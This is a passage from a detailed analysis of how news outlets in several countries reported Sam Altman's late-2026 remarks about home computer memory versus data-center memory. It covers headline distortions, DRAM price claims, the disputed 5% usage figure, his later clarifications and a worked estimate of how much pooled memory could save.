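| 2 November | Holwerda | "wants to take your RAM" | Adds a wish to take it |

"Hoarding" changes the meaning most. To hoard is to keep more than one needs while others go short, usually on purpose. Altman said the memory was in the wrong place, which can be true even if every owner bought a sensible amount. White made the same change in the body of the FRVR article, writing that Altman believes 32 gigabytes in a home computer is "tantamount to public greed". In TechRadar's article of 2 November, Benedict Collins wrote that Altman had claimed consumers "don't deserve DRAM". Altman was talking about efficiency and said nothing in the quoted passage about what anyone deserves.

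Engadget and Gadget Review portrayed Altman as accusing PC owners of hoarding memory, the same accusation critics had spent a year making against OpenAI. The evidence was thin in both cases.

The headlines about taking or stealing RAM present a claim about supply as a threat to people's property. OpenAI would gain almost nothing from used desktop modules, which don't fit most AI servers. Altman's argument can only affect chips that factories haven't yet made or sold. The realistic fear for PC owners is that their next computer will cost more or have less memory, which was already happening before he spoke.

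Most readers will have recognized that "All the RAM Should Belong to Me" was an exaggeration. "Hoarding" is more misleading because it sounds like a report of what he said, especially in de Boer's headline, which uses "says" to attribute the idea to him.

### What the reports said about prices

The next table covers four news articles from 30 October and Holwerda's post of 2 November.

| Source | Quotation | Mentions local inference | On prices | Uses the 40% figure | Blames |
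|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Nearly the whole passage | Yes | AI's demands made memory prices soar, and many people can't afford devices | Yes, with a link to Tom's Hardware | AI data centers, and OpenAI in particular |
| Sozinov | The "quite terrible" and cloud sentences | Yes | Data-center demand contributes to higher PC prices | No | AI demand in general |
| EconoTimes | The cloud sentence | Yes | Memory shortages help raise the cost of AI servers | No | Nobody |
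| McKay | The whole passage | Yes | OpenAI's building program directly drives prices up | No | OpenAI, and AI data centers in general |
| Holwerda | Everything from "quite terrible" on | No | Nothing | No | Nobody |

Some of these articles mention prices only as background. Sozinov's explanation, that memory makers are giving priority to data centers, fits the price record, and readers need it to understand why the remark annoyed people. EconoTimes instead cites a TrendForce forecast in which the shortage makes AI servers more expensive, which is also true but doesn't explain the anger.

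Other writers accused Altman or his company of helping to cause the shortage. In TechRadar on 31 October, David Nield called OpenAI "one of the companies responsible". Two days later, Collins wrote that Altman "had a hand in creating" the crisis and pointed to Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced in early 2025. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI is one of several large customers for memory.

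McKay's Gizmodo article makes a stronger claim. It first attributes the high price of DRAM to AI data centers "like OpenAI's", much as TechRadar does. Later it puts OpenAI's planned infrastructure spending at $750 billion through 2030 and says that the cost of this plan is "directly driving up prices" of DRAM and other components.

OpenAI is plainly big enough to affect prices, but McKay's wording makes it sound as if the company's $750 billion plan were enough to explain them. EconoTimes cites TrendForce's forecast that cloud companies' capital spending could exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027 alone. OpenAI's whole plan is half that amount, and spread evenly over five years it would come to $150 billion a year, or about a tenth of the cloud companies' 2027 spending. The two sums probably overlap, because cloud companies build some of the data centers that OpenAI uses.

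Contrary Research also dates a 30% price increase by Micron to September 2025, before OpenAI signed its letters in Seoul. McKay could fairly answer that the big AI companies were already planning their 2026 budgets by then, and that suppliers raise prices when they expect a large customer.

Only White used the 40% figure. He wrote that OpenAI "is allowed to" buy 40% of the world's DRAM output, and linked to the October 2025 Tom's Hardware article that had calculated the percentage. Contrary Research describes the same reports as saying that OpenAI "planned to consume up to 40%". White left out that this was a plan and that 40% was a maximum, so he presented a target for future years as something OpenAI was already entitled to do. The figure made Altman look like a hypocrite for complaining about a few gigabytes in a desktop while OpenAI took almost half the supply.

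None of the five accused OpenAI of stockpiling. White came closest, with a line about AI data centers "buying up unprocessed memory", which resembles the doubtful story that OpenAI had ordered uncut wafers. He didn't say anyone was storing it.

White also reported that Altman had blamed home users for straining the memory supply, but the quotation doesn't support this. Altman said that home memory was a poor use of a limited supply, not that home users had caused the shortage. PC and phone sales were falling in 2026, so a claim that home demand caused the shortage would have been wrong.

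McKay ended by saying he didn't expect the price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit to fall below $450 soon, "or ever". The cheapest such kit had cost just under $375 in about June, so $450 would be a 20% increase. These writers used the prices to show why Altman was the wrong person to make the point. His podcast remark, at the end of October, came too late to have caused any of the increase, and none of them suggested that it had.

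### The charge of self-interest

Several writers objected that Altman stood to gain from what he recommended. De Boer's subheading refers to OpenAI's "direct financial stake in cloud computing". McKay thought there was "an unobjectionable point buried somewhere in there", and imagined a utopian society that gave everyone access to shared computing power. But he concluded that Altman was describing "the distribution of resources optimal to him", in which people would pay for an OpenAI agent in a data center to write their documents and play their games.

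Sozinov made the case more carefully, arguing that OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, which customers reach through subscriptions and cloud services. If more people ran models at home, fewer would need a subscription. Sozinov also qualified the charge, noting that OpenAI releases some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that the industry would need data centers to train large models even if everyone ran them at home.

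OpenAI also has an interest as a buyer of memory, because if PC makers bought fewer chips, more would be left for other buyers and prices would fall. This interest is probably the weaker of the two. Halving the memory in all the PCs that makers expect to ship in 2026 would free only about 3% of the world's DRAM capacity, and OpenAI would have to compete with every other cloud customer for it. OpenAI also gains more when a person gives up on local AI and subscribes to ChatGPT than it does from the DRAM that person didn't buy.

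Altman's motive doesn't make his argument wrong. Sharing one copy of a model among many people saves memory, and a university or a public cloud could do it as well as OpenAI. But listeners had only Altman's word for the 5%, and since he benefits if people believe him, it is fair to ask for better evidence.

The phrase "global allocation perspective" deserves more suspicion than it got. It suggests a neutral planner who wants the most benefit from each chip, but Altman measured benefit only by how busy the chip is. People also value having memory available when they need it, as they do a spare tire. A model run at home works offline, keeps conversations private, and has no subscription price that someone could raise. White came close to this point when he worried about a future in which ordinary people rent their computing instead of owning it. Collins called Altman's view "a utilitarian's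 fantasy", in which people put up with expensive memory now for the sake of a more productive world later. That goes well beyond the podcast passage, where Altman said nothing about sacrifice, but the objection applies to any plan that counts only the total benefit.

### The 5% figure

EconoTimes noted on 30 October that Altman "did not explain how he measured the figure" of 5%. He was talking casually and may simply have meant "rarely".

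Taken literally, 5% of the time is 72 minutes a day, which is too low for many computers. Someone who works on an office PC 40 hours a week uses it 24% of the time, and a gamer who plays for three hours every evening uses theirs 12.5% of the time. For a family laptop used a few evenings a week, 5% may be about right or even too high.

If Altman meant local inference only, 5% looks high. With a single DDR5 module, a 15-gigabyte model running for 72 minutes, or 5% of a day, could write roughly 11,000 to 22,000 words, assuming each token is three-quarters of a word. Few people want to read that much from a chatbot in a day. Programmers and others who leave AI agents working unattended could use far more, but they are a small part of "everybody".

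Sozinov objected that Altman's argument ignores gaming, everyday applications and multitasking. A PC also uses memory for these tasks, so a low figure for the time it spends running AI doesn't show that its DRAM is idle. The figure would suggest waste if the owner had bought an extra 32 gigabytes only to run a model and never used it for anything else.

Reporters disagreed about what the 5% referred to. Sozinov understood it as a share of time, while Nield wrote that PCs "rarely make full use of their RAM", which is about how much of the memory is full. These measures can differ because a PC left untouched overnight can still have most of its memory filled by open browser tabs. Altman's wording supports the share of time, but it doesn't make clear whether a computer that is switched on but unattended counts as using its memory.

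Robertson attacked the figure most directly in GamesRadar+, calling it "bold and dangerously inaccurate". He joked that if Altman had used RAM in only 5% of the gaming PCs he had built, he couldn't have been very successful. The joke treats a share of time as a share of computers. Every working PC needs RAM, even if its owner uses the PC for only an hour a day.

He then suggested, more charitably, that Altman probably meant old or inactive computers whose memory data centers could still use. That reading doesn't fit the quotation, in which Altman talks about everybody's own computer and about people who expect to run AI on theirs. Old PCs are also a poor source of memory for AI servers, since many contain earlier types of DRAM.

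Altman's argument doesn't depend on the figure being exactly 5%. If home memory were in use 25% of the time and data-center memory 75%, each gigabyte in the cloud would still get three times as much use. But the comparison requires a figure for both, and Altman gave only one.

Sharing also saves less memory than low average use suggests, because people tend to want their computers at the same hours. Suppose that 100 people each use their memory 5% of the time, at random moments. Enough memory for ten of them would meet everyone's needs about 99% of the time. But if 40 of them play games at nine in the evening, the shared pool has to be large enough for 40, which still saves memory but far less than the 5% suggests. A gamer also can't use memory in the cloud without moving the game there, which means streaming it over the internet with some delay. AI models suit sharing much better, since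 a short wait for an answer matters less and many users can share the same copy of a model.

### Musk's joke and the readers' replies

Most of the public response was mockery. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk mocks OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's claim* describes a meme that Musk shared on X. The meme refers to a film and shows a German officer of the Second World War who appears to be hunting for people hiding sticks of DRAM. The line "The people deserve to have their RAM too!" is in the headlines of both that article and Moore (2026), which TechRadar published on 3 November with the comment "For once, Musk is right" under the headline.

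Musk co-founded OpenAI, later became a fierce opponent of Altman, and has an AI business that needs memory for its data centers. He is about as open to the charge of self-interest as Altman is. His joke also depended on the idea that someone would take people's memory away, which Altman hadn't proposed.

Tom's Hardware reported "plenty of ire across the internet", and TechRadar said that the comments had gone down badly with consumers. Neither report shows how common the anger was, since people who didn't mind the remark had little reason to post about it. TechRadar's headline and McKay's last paragraph both adapt the American gun owners' slogan about prying a weapon from "my cold, dead hands", which treats RAM as a possession under threat, whereas Altman had been talking about where scarce chips would be most useful.

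Holwerda responded that he was installing a 32-bit operating system on his laptop "just because I can". The laptop has 64 gigabytes of memory, of which the system he chose can use at most 4.

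## 3 to 17 November 2026: Altman's replies and how they were reported

Altman answered his critics on X on 3 November (4 November in Europe). PCWPlus.hu's *Sam Altman végre megszólalt, miután mindenkit kiborított a RAM-okkal kapcsolatos megjegyzésével* reproduces the post, a reply to two users. He wrote that "i actually do want the world to have tons of memory" and that he wanted people to put as much as they liked in their computers. He called it "fucking annoying that this was taken out of context" and said he had long been arguing for more memory production.

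According to 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼回应内存言论争议* (2026), Altman said in another reply that he wanted people to have a lot of memory and suggested making more of it. He also changed his display name to "Ram Altman" at a user's suggestion. The first post begins "but only because...", so he was probably explaining why he had agreed to the new name.

Altman's complaint about context is partly right. Many reports left out the sentences about local inference, and without them he seemed to be talking about everything people do with a home computer. But he did not say anywhere in the longer passage that people should have as much memory as they like, so even someone who had heard all of it could have been surprised by the posts.

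### The Semafor talk

Altman returned to the subject two weeks later, at a summit held by the news organization Semafor. 新浪网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼重申：我真希望所有人都能有大量内存，自己在家折腾硬件很棒* (2026) dates the talk to 17 November, but he probably spoke on the 16th by American time, because the article appeared shortly before noon in Beijing, when it was still the previous evening in New York.

GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists* has the fullest quotations. Altman said people had "misinterpreted" his remark, although "there is a true part of it". He praised home tinkering and said everybody should buy a lot of RAM, then corrected himself to "be able to buy". He said the true part was that, in a shortage, the best use of memory would be to share it and keep it "working 100% of the time", whereas a chip in a personal device is sometimes switched off.

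This was a milder position than the one he took on the podcast, where he called idle home memory "quite terrible" and said that "you want maximum utilization in the cloud". At Semafor he made the same claim about efficiency, describing sharing as optimal "whether or not we'll decide to do it". But he counted people's ability to run AI at home as a trade-off, and said that making the best use of a limited supply "maybe is not the reason to make the decision". That partly answers the objection that he had judged memory only by how much it was used.

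According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Sam Altman: Változtatni kell a memóriakezelésen* (2026), Altman also said he had predicted a memory bottleneck some years earlier and that DRAM prices had since risen five- or even sevenfold. This comes from one small Hungarian site, but the numbers are close to TrendForce's figures for contract prices.

### Making more memory

Altman proposed to fix the shortage by increasing production. Unless production increases, he can't have both things he wants, which are plenty of memory for people and well-supplied data centers. Adding 16 gigabytes to each of the 255 million PCs that IDC expects to ship in 2026 would take about 6% of the world's DRAM capacity. If that came out of other buyers' supply, and the elasticity of demand were 0.2 as in the earlier illustration, prices would rise by about a third (0.94^−5 ≈ 1.36).

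TechRadar's *Sam Altman backpedals*, by Alex Blake, called the solution "unconvincing" in its headline and asked whether Altman was "just trying to save face". József Ledneczki of PCWPlus.hu wrote that Altman's long campaign for more memory had not yet produced a tangible result.

The timetable alone is a good reason to doubt the proposal. Most of the important new fabs won't produce until 2028, so it offers little to anyone who needs a computer before then. Altman also can't carry it out himself, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron decide how much to build, and they remember the gluts that followed earlier booms.

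Altman's claim that he argued for more memory production before the backlash is believable, since OpenAI's October 2025 announcement already mentioned Samsung and SK Hynix raising their output. But a memory maker takes a large risk when it builds a fab, and a customer reduces that risk by placing a binding order, not by offering encouragement. OpenAI could therefore do more to increase production by committing to buy memory in 2028 and later, or by paying some of the price in advance, than by asking the world to make more. A large binding order for early 2027 would mostly take memory from other customers, because hardly any new capacity will be ready by then.

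HardverFokusz.hu reported in mid-November that a California judge had refused to halt a lawsuit accusing Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix of raising DRAM prices artificially. The ruling doesn't decide whether the accusation is true, but if it is, asking the companies to produce more is unlikely to help much.

### How much memory sharing could save

A simple example shows why Altman thinks sharing is efficient. A hundred PCs with 32 gigabytes each hold 3,200 gigabytes. Suppose each is in use 5% of the time, as he said, and that people come and go independently of one another. On average, five of them are active. The chance that more than 12 are active at the same moment is:

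P(more than 12) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(100−k), summed over k = 0 to 12, ≈ 0.0015

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 100. A shared pool of 384 gigabytes, enough for 12 users, would therefore meet demand 99.85% of the time. It would use 88% less memory and fall short for about two minutes a day.

Even this pool wouldn't be "working 100% of the time". With five users on average and room for 12, it would be 42% busy. A pool with room for only five would be busier, but somebody would have to wait 38% of the time. Large data centers have a real advantage here, because random ups and downs matter less with more users. A pool replacing ten thousand such PCs would need room for about 565 users to give the same level of service, and it would be 88% busy.

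The saving shrinks under more realistic assumptions. If everyone's 72 minutes a day fall within the same four evening hours, each person has a 30% chance of being active at any given moment in those hours, and the pool needs room for about 41 users to meet demand 99% of that time. Each PC also needs its own memory to start up, open a browser and display what the data center sends. In two of the table's cases, each PC has 8 gigabytes for this, and the pool supplies the other 24 to each active user.

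| Assumptions | Shared pool | Left in the PCs | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 GB | 3,200 GB | 3,200 GB | |
| Use at random times | 384 GB | 0 GB | 384 GB | 88% |
| Random times, 8 GB stays in each PC | 288 GB | 800 GB | 1,088 GB | 66% |
| Evening use only | 1,312 GB | 0 GB | 1,312 GB | 59% |
| Evening use only, 8 GB stays in each PC | 984 GB | 800 GB | 1,784 GB | 44% |

A saving of 44% is still large, but it is measured in gigabytes, and the scarce resource is factory capacity. If the pool in the last row were HBM, which takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, its 984 gigabytes would use as much wafer area as 2,952 gigabytes of DDR5. With the memory left in the PCs added, the total would be more than the hundred separate computers needed.

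The table is also unfair to Altman because it counts a private block of memory for every active user. That is right for a rented desktop or a streamed game, but users of an AI model can share one copy of the model. A data center can also serve customers in other time zones during its quiet hours. The case for sharing AI models is therefore much stronger than the last row suggests.

Sharing can save memory only when somebody is about to buy more. If people already own their computers, moving their work to a data center would leave 3,200 gigabytes idle, since home modules rarely fit AI servers, and would require at least 384 gigabytes of new memory.

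The example also treats every hour of use as equally valuable. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：PC上装内存太浪费，最好留给AI数据中心* (2026) pointed out on 31 October that Altman was assuming memory is worth more in a busy AI data center than in a computer used for spreadsheets, browsing, games or occasional local AI. A lawyer who keeps clients' files off other companies' servers, or someone who works on trains with no connection, may be willing to pay for memory that is idle 95% of the time. The same article observed that the customer with the biggest order usually decides where memory capacity goes. Allocation then depends on how much a buyer can pay, which isn't a reliable guide to how much good the memory will do.

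### OpenAI's own buying

Altman doesn't mention OpenAI's own memory purchases in any of the replies quoted here. On X he was trading jokes and complaints with users, so the omission isn't surprising. The Semafor talk was a better opportunity to ask, but the reports of it don't appear to record any question about the letters with Samsung and SK Hynix. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a separate statement.

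That left his argument without important evidence. He was comparing home memory with data-center memory, and OpenAI could disclose how much of the time its servers use their DRAM. A figure of 90% would help his argument, while 40% would make his "100%" look like wishful thinking. A reporter could have asked for the figure without asking about the confidential terms of any supply contract.

Some writers raised the conflict of interest themselves. 凤凰网's *奥特曼，改名“内存曼”* (2026) said that when one of the world's biggest memory buyers argues that memory is better off in the cloud, he sounds like both player and referee. Ledneczki wrote that OpenAI profits considerably from squeezing the hardware market. That claim is harder to defend, since OpenAI also pays the higher memory prices, and the memory makers collect them.

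### What later reports did with the first reading

Most reports treated the replies as a retreat and kept the harsher interpretation of the original remark. Amprazis (2026), in *Τρέχει να τα μαζέψει ο Altman*, called the replies clumsy damage control. The article's summary has Altman saying, in quotation marks, that it is awful for people to have RAM while data centers are short of it. He had instead talked about the world's supply and how little home computers use their memory. Blake gave a similar version and added that these were the data centers "his company wants to build".

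In *Sam Altman dă înapoi după ce s-a plâns că oamenii folosesc memorie*, Jucan (2026) went further and wrote that Altman had suggested all the world's DRAM should belong to companies. Less than a week earlier, McKay had made much the same claim as an obvious joke in a Gizmodo headline. In *Sam Altman says he reckons people should have RAM, actually*, Bentley (2026) was more careful and described Altman as "seeming to say the opposite" weeks before.

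The table compares five of the later reports.

| Date | Source | The original remark | Prices | OpenAI as a buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 凤凰网 | Explains that he was discussing local AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 November | PCWPlus.hu | Quotes only the "quite terrible" sentence | Says people were venting frustration about the memory crisis and the economy | Says OpenAI profits from the squeeze |
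| 7 November | 凤凰网 | Finds the logic sound but the timing painful | Gives the rise in shop prices | One of the biggest buyers |
| 17 November | 新浪网 | Quotes the passage without local AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| 19 November | HardverFokusz.hu | Presents it as a call to change how the world uses memory | Five- to sevenfold, as a prediction that came true | Nothing |

The article of 4 November came closest to correcting the first reading. It restored the context and noted that Altman had not withdrawn his view that data centers use memory more efficiently, and was only proposing that factories make enough for both. This account is fair to the posts and fits what he said at Semafor two weeks later.

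The 7 November article made the strongest connection to prices. It reported that a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit had gone from a little over $70 to almost $450 in a year, and that a fast 64-gigabyte kit had risen 485%, to more than $1,100. The 64-gigabyte kit would therefore have started at about $188, or $94 per 32 gigabytes. That is closer than $70 to the low of just over $100 recorded for Corsair's popular kit, so the $70 kit was probably unusually cheap. An increase from $100 to $450 is 4.5-fold, about the same as the rise in the average price of DRAM.

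It also collected some of the jokes. Users had invented a "Sam Altman Foundation" where people could donate memory sticks, and had disguised Halloween candy as RAM. GamesRadar+ reported that an engineer later wrote a tool that emails Altman about the unused memory in a person's PC.

By the time of the Semafor talk, much of the coverage was about whether Altman had changed his mind, and the connection to prices had weakened. 新浪网 repeated his assurances and the old quotation without saying what memory cost. HardverFokusz.hu brought up prices again two days later, but presented them as proof of Altman's foresight and didn't mention that OpenAI was one of the companies competing for the chips.

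The same article left out most of his new caution. It reported that he supported home tinkering but not his remark that efficiency might not be the reason to decide. It opened by saying he wanted fundamental changes in how people manage computer memory. Altman doesn't appear to have replied again by early December.
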